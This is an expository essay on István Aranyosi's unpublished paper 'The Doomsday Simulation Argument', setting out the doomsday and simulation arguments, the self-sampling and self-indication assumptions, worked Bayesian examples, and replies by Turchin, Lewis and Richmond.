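# Aranyosi's "The Doomsday Simulation Argument": the case that humanity will survive and that we are not simulated

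## The doomsday argument and the simulation argument

*The Doomsday Simulation Argument*, an unpublished paper by István Aranyosi (2004), presents an argument in the philosophy of probability that humanity will almost surely survive to technological maturity and that we almost surely do not live in a computer simulation. It combines two existing arguments. The doomsday argument, from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, is that early human extinction is more probable than the ordinary evidence suggests. The simulation argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, leaves three possibilities open, one of which is that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Judging the combination requires some familiarity with both arguments, especially with what each assumes about reasoning from one's own place among all observers.

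### The doomsday argument

Carter found the doomsday argument first but did not publish it at the time. Leslie heard rumours of it and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The argument starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. Bostrom puts the rank of people alive at the start of this century at about 60 billion. Other estimates run to about 100 billion, but only the order of magnitude matters for the argument.

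If humanity settles the galaxy and trillions of people are still to be born, then people alive now are among the very first humans. If humanity instead dies out within a century or so, our position is quite ordinary, because population has grown so steeply that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, argues that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional when we can fairly easily believe in an early extinction instead.

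*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* illustrates the reasoning with a thought experiment. A fair coin decides how many people will exist. If it lands heads, there is one person in each of a hundred numbered cubicles; if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 are occupied. You find yourself in a cubicle, cannot see its number, and assign heads and tails equal probability. Then you open the door and read the number 7. You had a one in ten chance of reading that number on tails, but only one in a hundred on heads. Because the 7 is ten times as likely on tails, your probability for tails should rise from 50% to about 91%.

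This reasoning depends on treating yourself as equally likely to occupy any of the filled cubicles. Bostrom calls the general rule the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It says that you should reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. Here the reference class is everyone in a cubicle. In the doomsday argument, all humans past, present and future take the place of the people in the cubicles, and birth ranks take the place of the door numbers.

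Now take two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever have been: 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) or 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion). Give each a prior probability of 0.5, the prior being the probability one assigns before considering birth rank. Your rank is about 6 × 10¹⁰, which is possible on both hypotheses. By SSA, the probability of having exactly that rank is 1/10¹¹ if the total is small and 1/10¹⁴ if it is large. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives:

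P(small total | rank) = (0.5 × 1/10¹¹) / (0.5 × 1/10¹¹ + 0.5 × 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 0.999

Any rank up to 10¹¹ would have given the same answer, because only the ratio of the two totals matters. The larger total is a thousand times the smaller, so the odds shift by a factor of a thousand in favor of the smaller total.

The result still depends on the prior. With a prior of 5% for the small total, the same factor of a thousand gives about 98%. With a prior of one in a thousand it gives an even chance, and with one in a million only about one in a thousand. Leslie bases the prior on a survey of concrete dangers such as nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway warming, then uses the doomsday argument to revise it. His revision is much milder than the one in the worked case. In the 1996 article, his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries rises from about 5% to 40%. Smith (1998), in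 a critical notice of Leslie's book, gives 5% and 30%, and reports that Leslie kept the second figure down because the universe may well be indeterministic. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, accordingly holds that someone who accepts the argument must only think the risk of early doom is greater than people had supposed, and need not think doom likely.

The argument also doesn't fix a date, because its hypotheses concern the number of births, and converting births into years requires an assumption about population. If the population stayed at 12 billion and each person lived 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the 40 billion births remaining under the small total would take about 270 years. With a population a hundred times smaller, they would take nearly 27,000 years.

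Giving two hypotheses equal priors is a simplification. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz instead spreads the prior evenly over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After the update, each total that is still possible has a probability inversely proportional to its size, so 10¹¹ is still a thousand times as probable as 10¹⁴. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones, and the thousand totals just above 10¹⁴ are together about as probable as 10¹¹ alone. Schwarz doubts that this result should disturb anyone. Bostrom had already answered a similar objection from Korb and Oliver. He replied that a flat prior poorly represents what we know about the dangers we face, and that even with the flat prior they chose, the doomsday update cut the expected human population by over 43%. The figure of 0.999 is therefore specific to the two-hypothesis case, but if one grants SSA, there is some shift toward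 smaller totals on any prior that gives serious weight to more than one total.

The reference class is a harder problem. SSA yields no probabilities until someone specifies the class, and different choices yield different results. If technology changes our descendants so much that they fall outside the class, a small total number of people in it no longer implies extinction. If the class includes intelligent beings on other planets, and many civilisations are long-lived and many short-lived, the shift vanishes. Most observers then live in the large civilisations, which gives each of us reason to expect to be in one, and our early birth rank merely cancels that expectation. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the doomsday argument absurd mainly because of this dependence on the reference class. Bostrom has compared choosing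 a reference class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians do without much worry. Neal replies that a prior at least reflects beliefs about the world, which a choice of reference class does not. His complaint seems fair, at least until someone finds a principled way to define the class.

It is also possible to keep SSA and add a second rule which undoes its effect. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Write N for the total number of humans, r for your birth rank and ∝ for "is proportional to". For any total large enough to include you:

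P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N)

P(N | you exist with rank r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N)

SIA multiplies the prior by N and SSA divides it by N, which restores the original prior. In the worked case, taking your existence into account raises the probability of the large total from 0.5 to about 0.999, and taking your birth rank into account returns it to 0.5. Neal points out that the choice of reference class also stops mattering, provided the class includes everyone who could have observed what you have.

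Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends SIA. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that a person who has not yet seen their room number should expect to be in the larger group. Olum holds that possible people should be treated the same as actual people, so the same expectation should hold when God creates only one of the groups.

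SIA has an awkward consequence in cosmology. If two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that theory a trillion times more probable. Physicists then need not bother with the experiment that would decide between them. Bostrom calls someone who reasons this way the presumptuous philosopher, and takes the case as grounds for rejecting SIA. Olum mostly accepts the result, but allows that theories of enormous universes may deserve a lower prior. Neither position is comfortable, and the doomsday argument requires accepting SSA and rejecting SIA.

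### The simulation argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, begins by assuming, without argument, that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses.

The next premise is that a posthuman civilisation, one with most of the technology that known physical laws and resources permit, would have enough computing power to run ancestor simulations. These are simulations of the civilisation's own past, detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, assuming 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations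 per second, so it would need only about a millionth of a second even on the high estimate. Simulating the surrounding world adds little computation, because the simulators can leave out whatever nobody is observing. The argument would still work if these figures were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Bostrom then asks what fraction of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations:

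f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of such people who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with the interest and the resources.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that these interested civilisations run.

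The formula is less forbidding than it looks. For every real history there are on average f_P f_I N_I simulated ones, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the real history itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested, and that each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. There are then a hundred simulated histories for every real one, and f_sim is about 99%. To push it down to 1%, one would have to reduce the interested fraction from one in a hundred to one in a million. Bostrom expects N_I to be far larger than a million, so f_sim will be close to 1 unless one of the other two fractions is minute. At least one of three things must therefore hold:

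1. f_P ≈ 0: almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. f_I ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed that the formula can fail if civilisations that run simulations have far smaller populations before the posthuman stage than civilisations that do not. They restored the three-way conclusion in two ways, one by assuming that this difference is not astronomically large and the other by comparing only people at our own point in history.

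The first alternative sounds like the doomsday argument's conclusion, but it is weaker because humanity could fail to become posthuman and still continue near its present level of technology for a very long time, or collapse into small primitive societies that last indefinitely. The second would require a remarkable convergence, with virtually every advanced civilisation either losing interest in its past or banning such simulations and enforcing the ban on every individual able to run one.

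Bostrom argues that at least one of the three alternatives is true, not that we live in a simulation. The 2003 paper recommends dividing one's belief roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it, and notes that a person can accept the argument while rejecting the hypothesis. New evidence could shift belief from one alternative to another. If we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, that would count heavily against the first two, and we would have to conclude that we were probably already in a simulation.

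### Two indifference principles

The third alternative is about a population, so Bostrom needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about yourself, which he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information on whether your own experiences are more or less likely than others to be simulated, your degree of belief that you are in a simulation should equal x. Bostrom compares this to a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of the population carry it and you have never had your DNA tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, however much you differ from other people in other ways.

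Like SSA, the bland indifference principle spreads belief evenly over the positions one might occupy, so a reader who distrusts the doomsday argument might suspect that the simulation argument has the same fault. Bostrom answers in the 2003 paper that the doomsday argument needs a much stronger premise. Leslie treats us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live, although we know that we live in the early 21st century. The bland principle covers only people who cannot tell which group they belong to.

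Suppose that ninety of a hundred occupied cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red, and that you cannot see the outside of yours. You should be 90% confident that it is blue, which is all the bland principle requires. Leslie's reasoning corresponds to a later step, when you have read the number 7 and use it to work out how many other people exist. That step also applies less naturally to humanity, because the person in the cubicle was ignorant of the number for a while, whereas none of us was ever ignorant of roughly when we live and then found out. The doomsday argument depends on how probable our birth rank would have seemed to someone who did not yet know it, and it uses SSA to assign that probability.

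The two rules also compare different things. The bland principle applies once the fraction of simulated people is given, and divides belief among the people in that one world. It doesn't affect how probable a world with many people is compared with a world with few. The doomsday argument uses SSA to compare the probabilities of a history of 10¹¹ people and one of 10¹⁴.

Bostrom is comparing how much the principles demand, and he does not reject the stronger kind. *Anthropic Bias* defends a stronger principle that implies the bland one as a special case. But the bland principle does not imply the stronger one, so a person who finds SSA unacceptable can drop the doomsday argument and still hold that someone who cannot tell whether they are simulated should set their credence by the proportion of observers who are.

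## Aranyosi's argument that neither conclusion holds

### The 2004 paper

Aranyosi deposited *The Doomsday Simulation Argument* in PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science, on 26 January 2004. He finished his doctorate in 2005, with a dissertation on physicalism and consciousness. Another repository, Cogprints, lists the paper as unrefereed in a record dated 27 January 2004. PhilSci-Archive's list of items by Aranyosi, generated in March 2026, contains only this paper and still marks it as unpublished.

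Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, cites Aranyosi's paper among the works that discuss the two arguments together. The paper's short bibliography includes Leslie's 1996 book and Smith's critical notice of it, two papers by Bostrom, an essay by David Chalmers on the film *The Matrix*, a book on computer models of societies, a geology textbook and an unpublished manuscript by Aranyosi. In a note attached to the paper's record, he says that it combines two paradoxical arguments but involves no paradox, and he hopes it can still be interesting.

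Aranyosi draws two conclusions and calls each of them "almost sure":

1. Humanity will survive long enough to become posthuman.
2. Our world is not a simulated one.

The discussion below is based on the paper's abstract, which gives these conclusions without the steps that lead to them, so none of the derivations is Aranyosi's.

Aranyosi claims to be almost sure that humanity will survive and that we are not simulated, which is a much stronger position than rejecting the two source arguments. Someone who rejects the doomsday argument returns to the risk of extinction that ordinary evidence supports, which might be 5% or 50%. Someone unconvinced by the simulation argument may have no firm opinion about whether we are simulated. Aranyosi is also almost sure that both of his conclusions are true together, whereas Bostrom claims only that at least one of three propositions is true. If "almost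 sure" means at least 99% for each conclusion, the probability that both are true is at least 98%.

### What is left of Bostrom's three alternatives

Aranyosi's two propositions rule out early extinction and our being simulated. If Bostrom is right that at least one of his three alternatives holds, then posthuman civilisations almost never run ancestor simulations, which is the only remaining alternative.

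Aranyosi's conclusions are consistent with the simulation argument. They also fit a consequence that Bostrom drew from it in 2003, that people who do not think they are simulated are not entitled to expect descendants who will run many simulations of their ancestors. The two philosophers disagree about how much we know. Bostrom writes on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that we currently lack grounds for eliminating any of the three alternatives, while Aranyosi's conclusions eliminate two of them.

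Aranyosi words the remaining alternative slightly differently from Bostrom, which changes its meaning. In Bostrom's version, any given posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of these simulations. In Aranyosi's, it is very unlikely that *some* posthuman civilisation will run them, which most naturally means that probably none will. Suppose there are a million posthuman civilisations, and a hundred of them run a hundred simulations each. Any given civilisation is then very unlikely to run simulations, as Bostrom's version requires, yet some certainly do. There are 10,000 simulated histories and at least a million real ones, so at most about 1% of people like us are simulated. All three alternatives are then false as Aranyosi words them, but Bostrom's argument is unaffected. Aranyosi's restatement is probably just loose, and Bostrom's wording is safer to use.

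A second gap is between humanity and civilisations in general. Bostrom's formula contains the fraction of all human-level civilisations that become posthuman, while Aranyosi's first conclusion is about our species. Humanity could survive even if nearly every civilisation like it dies out, and in that case we could infer nothing about what posthumans do with their computers. But this requires a reason to think humanity is exceptional, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

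If we set those complications aside, Aranyosi needs posthumans to abstain from simulation almost without exception. Harris later argued in *The simulation argument reconsidered* that posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run such simulations, and that the simulation argument therefore gives little support to the idea that we are simulated. Harris builds on a danger that Preston Greene described in 2018. Simulations inside simulations all draw on the computers at the bottom level, and whoever owns those computers may shut everything down to save resources. A civilisation that might itself be simulated therefore takes a risk by running its own simulations, and Harris concludes that civilisations abstain for this reason.

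Bostrom replies on the website that the abstention would have to be very nearly universal. Most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of posthuman civilisations valued simulations above their own safety, or if a few individuals ran them against the general interest. This seems right, since a single civilisation might run millions of simulations.

Harris's reasoning also fits badly with Aranyosi's second conclusion. A civilisation has reason to fear being switched off only to the extent that it thinks it may be simulated. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, object to the reasoning partly because it presupposes a further level of simulators above us. If we can be almost sure that we are not simulated, our posthuman descendants presumably can be too, and they lose most of their reason to abstain. A very small chance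 of being switched off might still worry a cautious civilisation with a great deal to lose, but it would hardly worry every civilisation.

The other option is to accept that posthumans may run any number of simulations but reject one of Bostrom's premises. Brian Weatherson does this in *Are You a Sim?*. According to *The Simulation Argument*, he accepts that simulated people far outnumber the rest, but denies that this should make you confident of being one of them. He considers four interpretations of the bland indifference principle and finds that none supports Bostrom's argument. Bostrom replies that Weatherson has misread the principle.

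One could instead deny that a computer can be conscious. A simulation would then contain no people, so nobody would have to wonder whether they were in one. This may not be enough either, because *Innocence Lost*, another paper in the collection, argues that we could well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious. Denying computer consciousness also leaves the doomsday argument as strong as before, since it has no bearing on birth rank.

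In the abstract, Aranyosi restates the three alternatives without disputing any premise behind them or taking a position on whether posthumans will run simulations, so the abstract doesn't show which of these courses he would choose.

### How each argument weakens the other

The doomsday argument assumes that you know your birth rank. But a simulated person could have all your evidence for being roughly the 60 billionth human and be wrong, because they came into existence inside a posthuman computer long after the real 60 billionth human died. If such simulations are common, most observers have an apparently early rank, so having one is poor evidence that humanity will end soon.

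Conversely, if the doomsday argument makes early extinction very probable, there will probably be no posthumans to simulate anyone, so we are probably not simulated.

These two thoughts can't be combined to show that we will survive and are not simulated. The first counters the doomsday argument only by supposing that we may well be simulated, and the second counters the simulation argument only by supposing that doom is likely. Once we reject the doomsday argument, we can no longer use it against the simulation argument, and the same holds in reverse.

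Turchin and colleagues read Aranyosi as assuming that the two arguments cancel each other. Even if they did, we would only return to the probabilities we had before hearing either one. We would be almost certain that humanity will survive and that we are not simulated only if we had been almost certain of both beforehand.

### Three possible worlds

A numerical example makes the conflict easier to see. It comes from neither Aranyosi nor Bostrom. Suppose there are only three ways things could be, and that each has a prior probability of one third:

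- **D (doom):** humanity dies out after 10¹¹ people.
- **A (abstention):** 10¹⁴ people live, and nobody runs ancestor simulations.
- **S (simulation):** 10¹⁴ people live, and posthumans run 1,000 simulations of the first 10¹¹.

World S contains 10¹⁴ real people and 10¹⁴ simulated ones. A thousand simulations is modest by Bostrom's estimates of posthuman computing power.

Your evidence is that you appear to be among the first 10¹¹ humans. This is true of everyone in D, one person in a thousand in A, and, in S, the first 10¹¹ real people and everyone who is simulated. Aranyosi's joint conclusion is true of you if you live in A or are one of the real people in S. How probable that is depends on the rule for reasoning from your own place among observers.

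Start with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with every real and simulated person in the reference class. The probability of an apparently early rank in each world is:

P(early | D) = 10¹¹ / 10¹¹ = 1

P(early | A) = 10¹¹ / 10¹⁴ = 0.001

P(early | S) = (10¹¹ + 10¹⁴) / (2 × 10¹⁴) = 0.5005

Nearly all of the 0.5005 comes from simulated people. The real ones account for only 10¹¹ / (2 × 10¹⁴), or 0.0005. Because the priors are equal they drop out, and the probability that you face no early extinction and are not simulated is:

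(0.001 + 0.0005) / (1 + 0.001 + 0.5005) ≈ 0.001

The probability of A is about 0.1%. Doom gets two thirds of the probability, and being simulated gets almost all of the remaining third. The simulations have weakened the doomsday argument, because doom is a thousand times as likely as A but only twice as likely as S. But nearly all the probability that doom loses goes to the possibility that you are simulated.

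Changing the number of simulations does not help. With no simulations, S is the same as A and the joint probability is 0.2%. As the number grows without limit, the probability falls towards 0.05%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the doomsday shift, so it might look more promising. Olum would first multiply each prior by the number of people in the world concerned, which favors A over D by 1,000 to 1 and S over D by 2,000 to 1. At that point, before you consider your rank, survival is practically certain, although there is still a one in three chance that you are simulated. Then your apparent rank comes in, and the effect is the same as counting the people in each world who have your evidence. In units of 10¹¹ there is 1 in D, 1 in A and 1,001 in S. Only two of these 1,003 units consist of real people in a world that avoids early extinction:

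(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1,001) ≈ 0.002

The result is 0.2%. Doom has practically vanished, at 0.1%, and the probability of being simulated is 99.7%.

A more cautious rule is available. As Bostrom put it in a message to an internet discussion list, the simulation argument needs only a reference class of experiences that people cannot tell apart. Suppose we go no further than that. The class then consists of people who appear to have your rank. Everybody in it has your evidence in all three worlds, so the evidence favors none of them and each stays at one third. Indifference applies only inside S, where one person in 1,001 is real:

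1/3 + (1/3 × 1/1,001) ≈ 0.334

This probability of 33% is much better for Aranyosi, but it is far from almost sure. Nearly all of it is the prior probability of A.

All three calculations allow that your rank might be only apparent. Suppose instead that you take it as a fact that you are among the first 10¹¹ humans ever to exist, and count simulated people as later births, which in a sense they are. You then cannot be simulated, since every simulated person comes after the first 10¹¹. But the doomsday argument returns at full strength. Under SSA the probabilities of an early rank are now 1 in D, 0.001 in A and 0.0005 in S, and so:

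P(D | early) = 1 / (1 + 0.001 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.9985

Doom has a probability of 99.85%, and the joint conclusion has the other 0.15%. SIA would cancel this shift as well. Each world contains exactly 10¹¹ people with a genuinely early rank, so each world keeps its prior probability of one third. The joint conclusion holds in A and S, so its probability would be two thirds.

| Rule | Early extinction | Simulated | Neither |
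|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the class | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Priors on worlds fixed, indifference only within S | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Rank taken as genuine, SSA | 99.85% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Rank taken as genuine, SIA | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |

### What the joint conclusion would need

Equal priors are artificial, and the result depends on which priors we choose. We can therefore ask how confident someone would have to be at the start for the joint conclusion to reach a probability of 99%.

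Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the prior probability of doom plus half the prior probability of S could be no more than about one in 100,000. Hardly anyone who has thought about nuclear war or engineered disease would put the risk of extinction that low. SIA allows a higher prior for doom, up to about 1% if the prior for S were zero. But the prior for S could be at most about one in 100,000, even if there were no risk of extinction. An argument like Harris's would have to show that a future with many simulations is extremely improbable, and Bostrom's point about the few who do not abstain from running them makes that hard to believe. If the priors on worlds stay fixed, A needs a prior of about 99%, which amounts to assuming both of Aranyosi's conclusions.

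Leaving posthumans out of the reference class stops the shift towards doom, but it doesn't rescue the first conclusion, because a long future is then only as likely as it was before. In the example, everyone who still counts has an apparently early rank in all three worlds, so the evidence doesn't favor any world. The joint probability is 33%, the same as under the cautious rule.

The most favorable row of the table combines SIA with a rank taken as genuine, but the second assumption is hard to justify. In world S, for each early rank, 1,001 people have exactly the same evidence that they hold it, and 1,000 of them would be wrong to take it as genuine. Perhaps, as some philosophers' views of knowledge imply, a real person can know something that a simulated duplicate cannot, because the real person has seen other people and looked at real census figures. But the duplicates would say the same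 about themselves, and a defender of Aranyosi would need to explain why you may rely on reasoning that leads nearly everyone who uses it to a false conclusion.

Weatherson's rejection of the bland principle could lead to the same figure. If you keep the priors on worlds fixed and are confident that you are real even in S, the joint conclusion again has a probability of two thirds. In both cases its probability is one minus the prior risk of early extinction, so the near-certainty has to come from a survey of the dangers. If that survey gave a 5% risk of extinction before the posthuman stage, the joint conclusion would have a probability of 95%, and neither the doomsday argument nor the simulation argument would have raised it.

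## Writers who combine or rank the two arguments differently

### A simulation that ends soon

Turchin and colleagues reply briefly to Aranyosi in their 2019 paper. They hold that the doomsday and simulation arguments support each other and together imply that you are most likely in a simulation that will probably end soon.

Their reason is that people know their birth order only inside their own simulation. Doomsday reasoning should therefore apply to the duration of the simulation you are in, rather than to everyone, real and simulated. If you appear to be the 60 billionth human, you may be wrong about real history, but you are still somewhere in a simulation that begins and ends.

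They also argue that early human extinction would not make simulation unlikely, because the simulators need not be our descendants. An alien civilisation might simulate many planets to work out why it sees no other civilisations, and it could do so even if humanity died out. They concede that if our extinction were inevitable, that would be evidence that other civilisations are fragile too.

To estimate how long a simulation has left, they use the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random moment in the lifetime of the thing observed. On that assumption, the future has an even chance of being shorter than the past, and a 95% chance of lasting between 1/39 and 39 times as long. Turchin reports in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* that Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old and estimated that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million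 more years.

A simulation may have a much shorter past. Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators would want to simulate about 150 years, from the start of the 20th century to the arrival of self-improving AI. If our simulation began in 1900, it had run for 126 years by 2026. Gott's rule gives it an even chance of ending within the next 126 years, but the 95% range for its remaining time is about three to 4,900 years. So any confidence that the end is near comes mainly from the guess about what simulators want.

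They add that short simulations take less computing power and should therefore outnumber long ones, so that simulations of a single life would be far more common than simulations of all history. But your chance of being in either kind depends on how many people it contains in total. One simulation of all history contains about a hundred billion lives, so it would take that many single-life simulations to hold as many people. By Bostrom's estimates, simulating the minds takes most of the computing power, so both would need about the same amount. The lower demands of each short simulation are therefore much weaker evidence that we are in one than a count of simulations would suggest.

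It is also unclear whether the end of a simulation would be human extinction. Turchin and colleagues point out that the inhabitants would hardly care whether a simulated catastrophe killed them or somebody switched the computer off. But whether a shutdown would undermine Aranyosi's claim that humanity will survive depends on who runs the simulation. If humanity's descendants run it, humanity has already reached the posthuman stage, even if they switch us off. Aranyosi would then be right that humanity survives and wrong only that we are not simulated. If aliens invented us, there may never have been a real human species to survive. Turchin and colleagues also describe simulations built to resurrect the dead, whose inhabitants would move to another world when the simulation ended.

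Another difficulty is that simulated people may be wrong about their past. Turchin and colleagues think this strengthens their case, since a simulation created yesterday with false memories will most likely end tomorrow. In the draft, Turchin grants that people in a simulation usually do not know how long it has been running, but maintains that their clocks can only overstate that time. He compares this to opening a cinema door at a random moment. You can expect the film to end in about an hour, even if the story covers years of a character's life.

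The comparison leaves out that you already know how long films usually last, while a character in the film does not. The clocks could also understate the time. Turchin and colleagues themselves suggest that simulators might rewind a simulation to correct a glitch, and a rewound simulation has run for longer than its calendar shows. Gott's rule cannot give an estimate without a reliable figure for the time elapsed.

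Turchin's draft weakens the reply to Aranyosi in two other places. Turchin suggests that a civilisation could escape the doomsday argument by running many simulations of its past, because an observer would then no longer know their real birth order. This is very close to the idea that simulations undermine the argument. Turchin also puts the chance that doomsday reasoning is valid at around 0.4, based on a rough estimate of researchers' opinions. That is low for an argument that is supposed to make an early end probable.

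Aranyosi's abstract does not answer this reply, since it does not discuss how long a simulation might last. This omission matters less than it may seem, because the reasoning about duration applies only to people who already accept that they are simulated, and his second conclusion is that we are not.

### Simulation without doom

Lewis holds that the simulation argument succeeds but the doomsday argument fails, because the two differ significantly. One difference comes from an earlier paper, *A note on the Doomsday Argument* (2009), in which Lewis argues that proponents of the doomsday argument overlook the lesson of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

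Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. Experimenters will wake her once, on Monday, if a fair coin lands heads, and twice, on Monday and Tuesday, if it lands tails. They erase her memory after each waking, so she cannot tell which day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers answer one half, because the coin is fair and she knew that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer one third, because there are three possible wakings and only one of them follows heads. Now suppose that the experimenters tell her it is Monday:

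Halfer: P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Thirder: P(heads | Monday) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

If heads stands for a short human history and Monday for an early birth rank, the doomsday shift is the halfer's increase in credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. The thirder starts out favoring the longer history, as SIA recommends, and learning that it is Monday only cancels that preference.

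Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, concludes that thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem should consider the doomsday argument ineffective, while halfers should agree that doom is imminent, though Dieks thinks halfers are wrong. Without relying on SIA, Dieks argues that forgetting the date should already change our beliefs about the future, and that learning it again changes them back. The doomsday argument then gives us no information about how likely extinction is, which we can learn only from experience. Some philosophers, including Bostrom, avoid having to choose between these two positions by answering one half both before and after Beauty learns the day, but this requires departing from the usual way of updating on new information.

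The puzzle also suggests how someone could reject the doomsday argument but keep the simulation argument. Lewis's abstract does not list the differences between the two, so this is a reconstruction. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a history has no simulations or 1,000 simulations of it. A thirder spreads belief evenly over 1,002 positions, one in the first case and 1,001 in the second, and is 99.8% confident of being simulated. Learning that we were real would make the two cases equally probable again, just as heads and tails become equally probable for a thirder who learns that it is Monday. The shift toward the case with simulations remains because nobody can tell us that we are real, whereas the shift in the doomsday case cancels because we appear to know our birth rank.

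Bostrom's own argument relies on a weaker assumption than this. Halfers and thirders agree that if the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. The bland indifference principle likewise applies only to dividing belief among people in the same world, so a halfer can accept it too.

Thomas reaches the same pair of verdicts as Lewis. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas starts from the rule that your degree of belief should usually match the chances you know of, modifies it for some exceptional cases, and uses the result both to solve Sleeping Beauty and to rebut the doomsday argument. In the later *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas argues that "I am simulated" is much more likely than not. "Likely" here means likely on our evidence, so the claim could hold even if conscious simulations were impossible, provided we did not know that.

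These verdicts support Aranyosi's first conclusion only by removing an objection to it. They count against his second conclusion, since Lewis presents the simulation argument as a reason to raise your estimate of the probability that you are simulated.

The inference from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to humanity's situation is also open to dispute. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) warns against careless analogies between Beauty's situation and ours, and distinguishes several versions of the experiment. One version supports the answer one third and another supports one half, whether or not one accepts SIA. So someone who answers one third in the original puzzle still has to show that our situation resembles it in the right way.

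### Doom without simulation

Alasdair Richmond (2017) ranks the arguments the other way round in *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, arguing that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusions. The paper begins with a "Doomsday lottery".

The abstract doesn't explain the lottery, but an example from an earlier paper gives an idea of how it might work. Richmond (2007), in *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds*, adapts one of Leslie's illustrations, in which an urn contains your name and either nine others or 999 others. You think the smaller number has a probability of 5%. Somebody draws the names one by one, and yours comes up third:

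P(ten names | third) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

If a small number of names stands for early extinction, and only the large number allows for posthumans who run simulations, the probability that such posthumans ever exist falls from 95% to 16%. The probability that they are simulating you is then at most 16%.

When you apply this reasoning to yourself, it depends on whether your birth rank is genuine. If you know it is, you already know you aren't simulated and do not need the lottery. If it may be only apparent, the lottery draw is hardly evidence against a world full of simulated people. A defender would need a reason to leave possible simulated people out of the calculation. Richmond claims that the anti-simulation arguments use more robust reference classes than Bostrom's and need no principle of indifference.

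Richmond also claims that these arguments better respect the requirement of total evidence, which is to take into account everything you know. The 2007 paper illustrates what can go wrong when you ignore this requirement. In 1714 Tobias Swinden argued that Hell is inside the Sun and has room for at least 10¹¹ damned souls. If 6 × 10⁹ people live on Earth, and you treat yourself as a random soul unsure of its location, you are about 94% likely to be in Hell already. This conclusion could even fit your experience if the damned realise their situation only gradually.

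Richmond objects that you would have to be right about the size of the two populations while being deluded about where you are. If you were in Hell, much of what you believe about the world would be false, and you would have no good reason to trust the population figures. Simulation raises a similar worry, because our estimates of posthuman computing power come from the physics we observe, and if we are simulated, the simulators' physics may be different.

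Turchin and colleagues answer an objection of this type with an example in which an apparently omniscient alien tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth, and if it isn't, you are dreaming it. You are dreaming either way, even though you cannot trust what you hear in dreams.

Bostrom can reason in a similar way. If we are not simulated, our physics is a good guide to what posthumans could compute, and his three alternatives follow from it. If we are simulated, simulated people exist, though we may know very little about how many there are or who runs the computers. Swinden cannot reply this way, because if we are on Earth, nothing we observe supports his estimate of the population of Hell. Richmond's objection therefore weakens detailed claims about simulators, such as Turchin's 150-year runs, more than it weakens Bostrom's argument.

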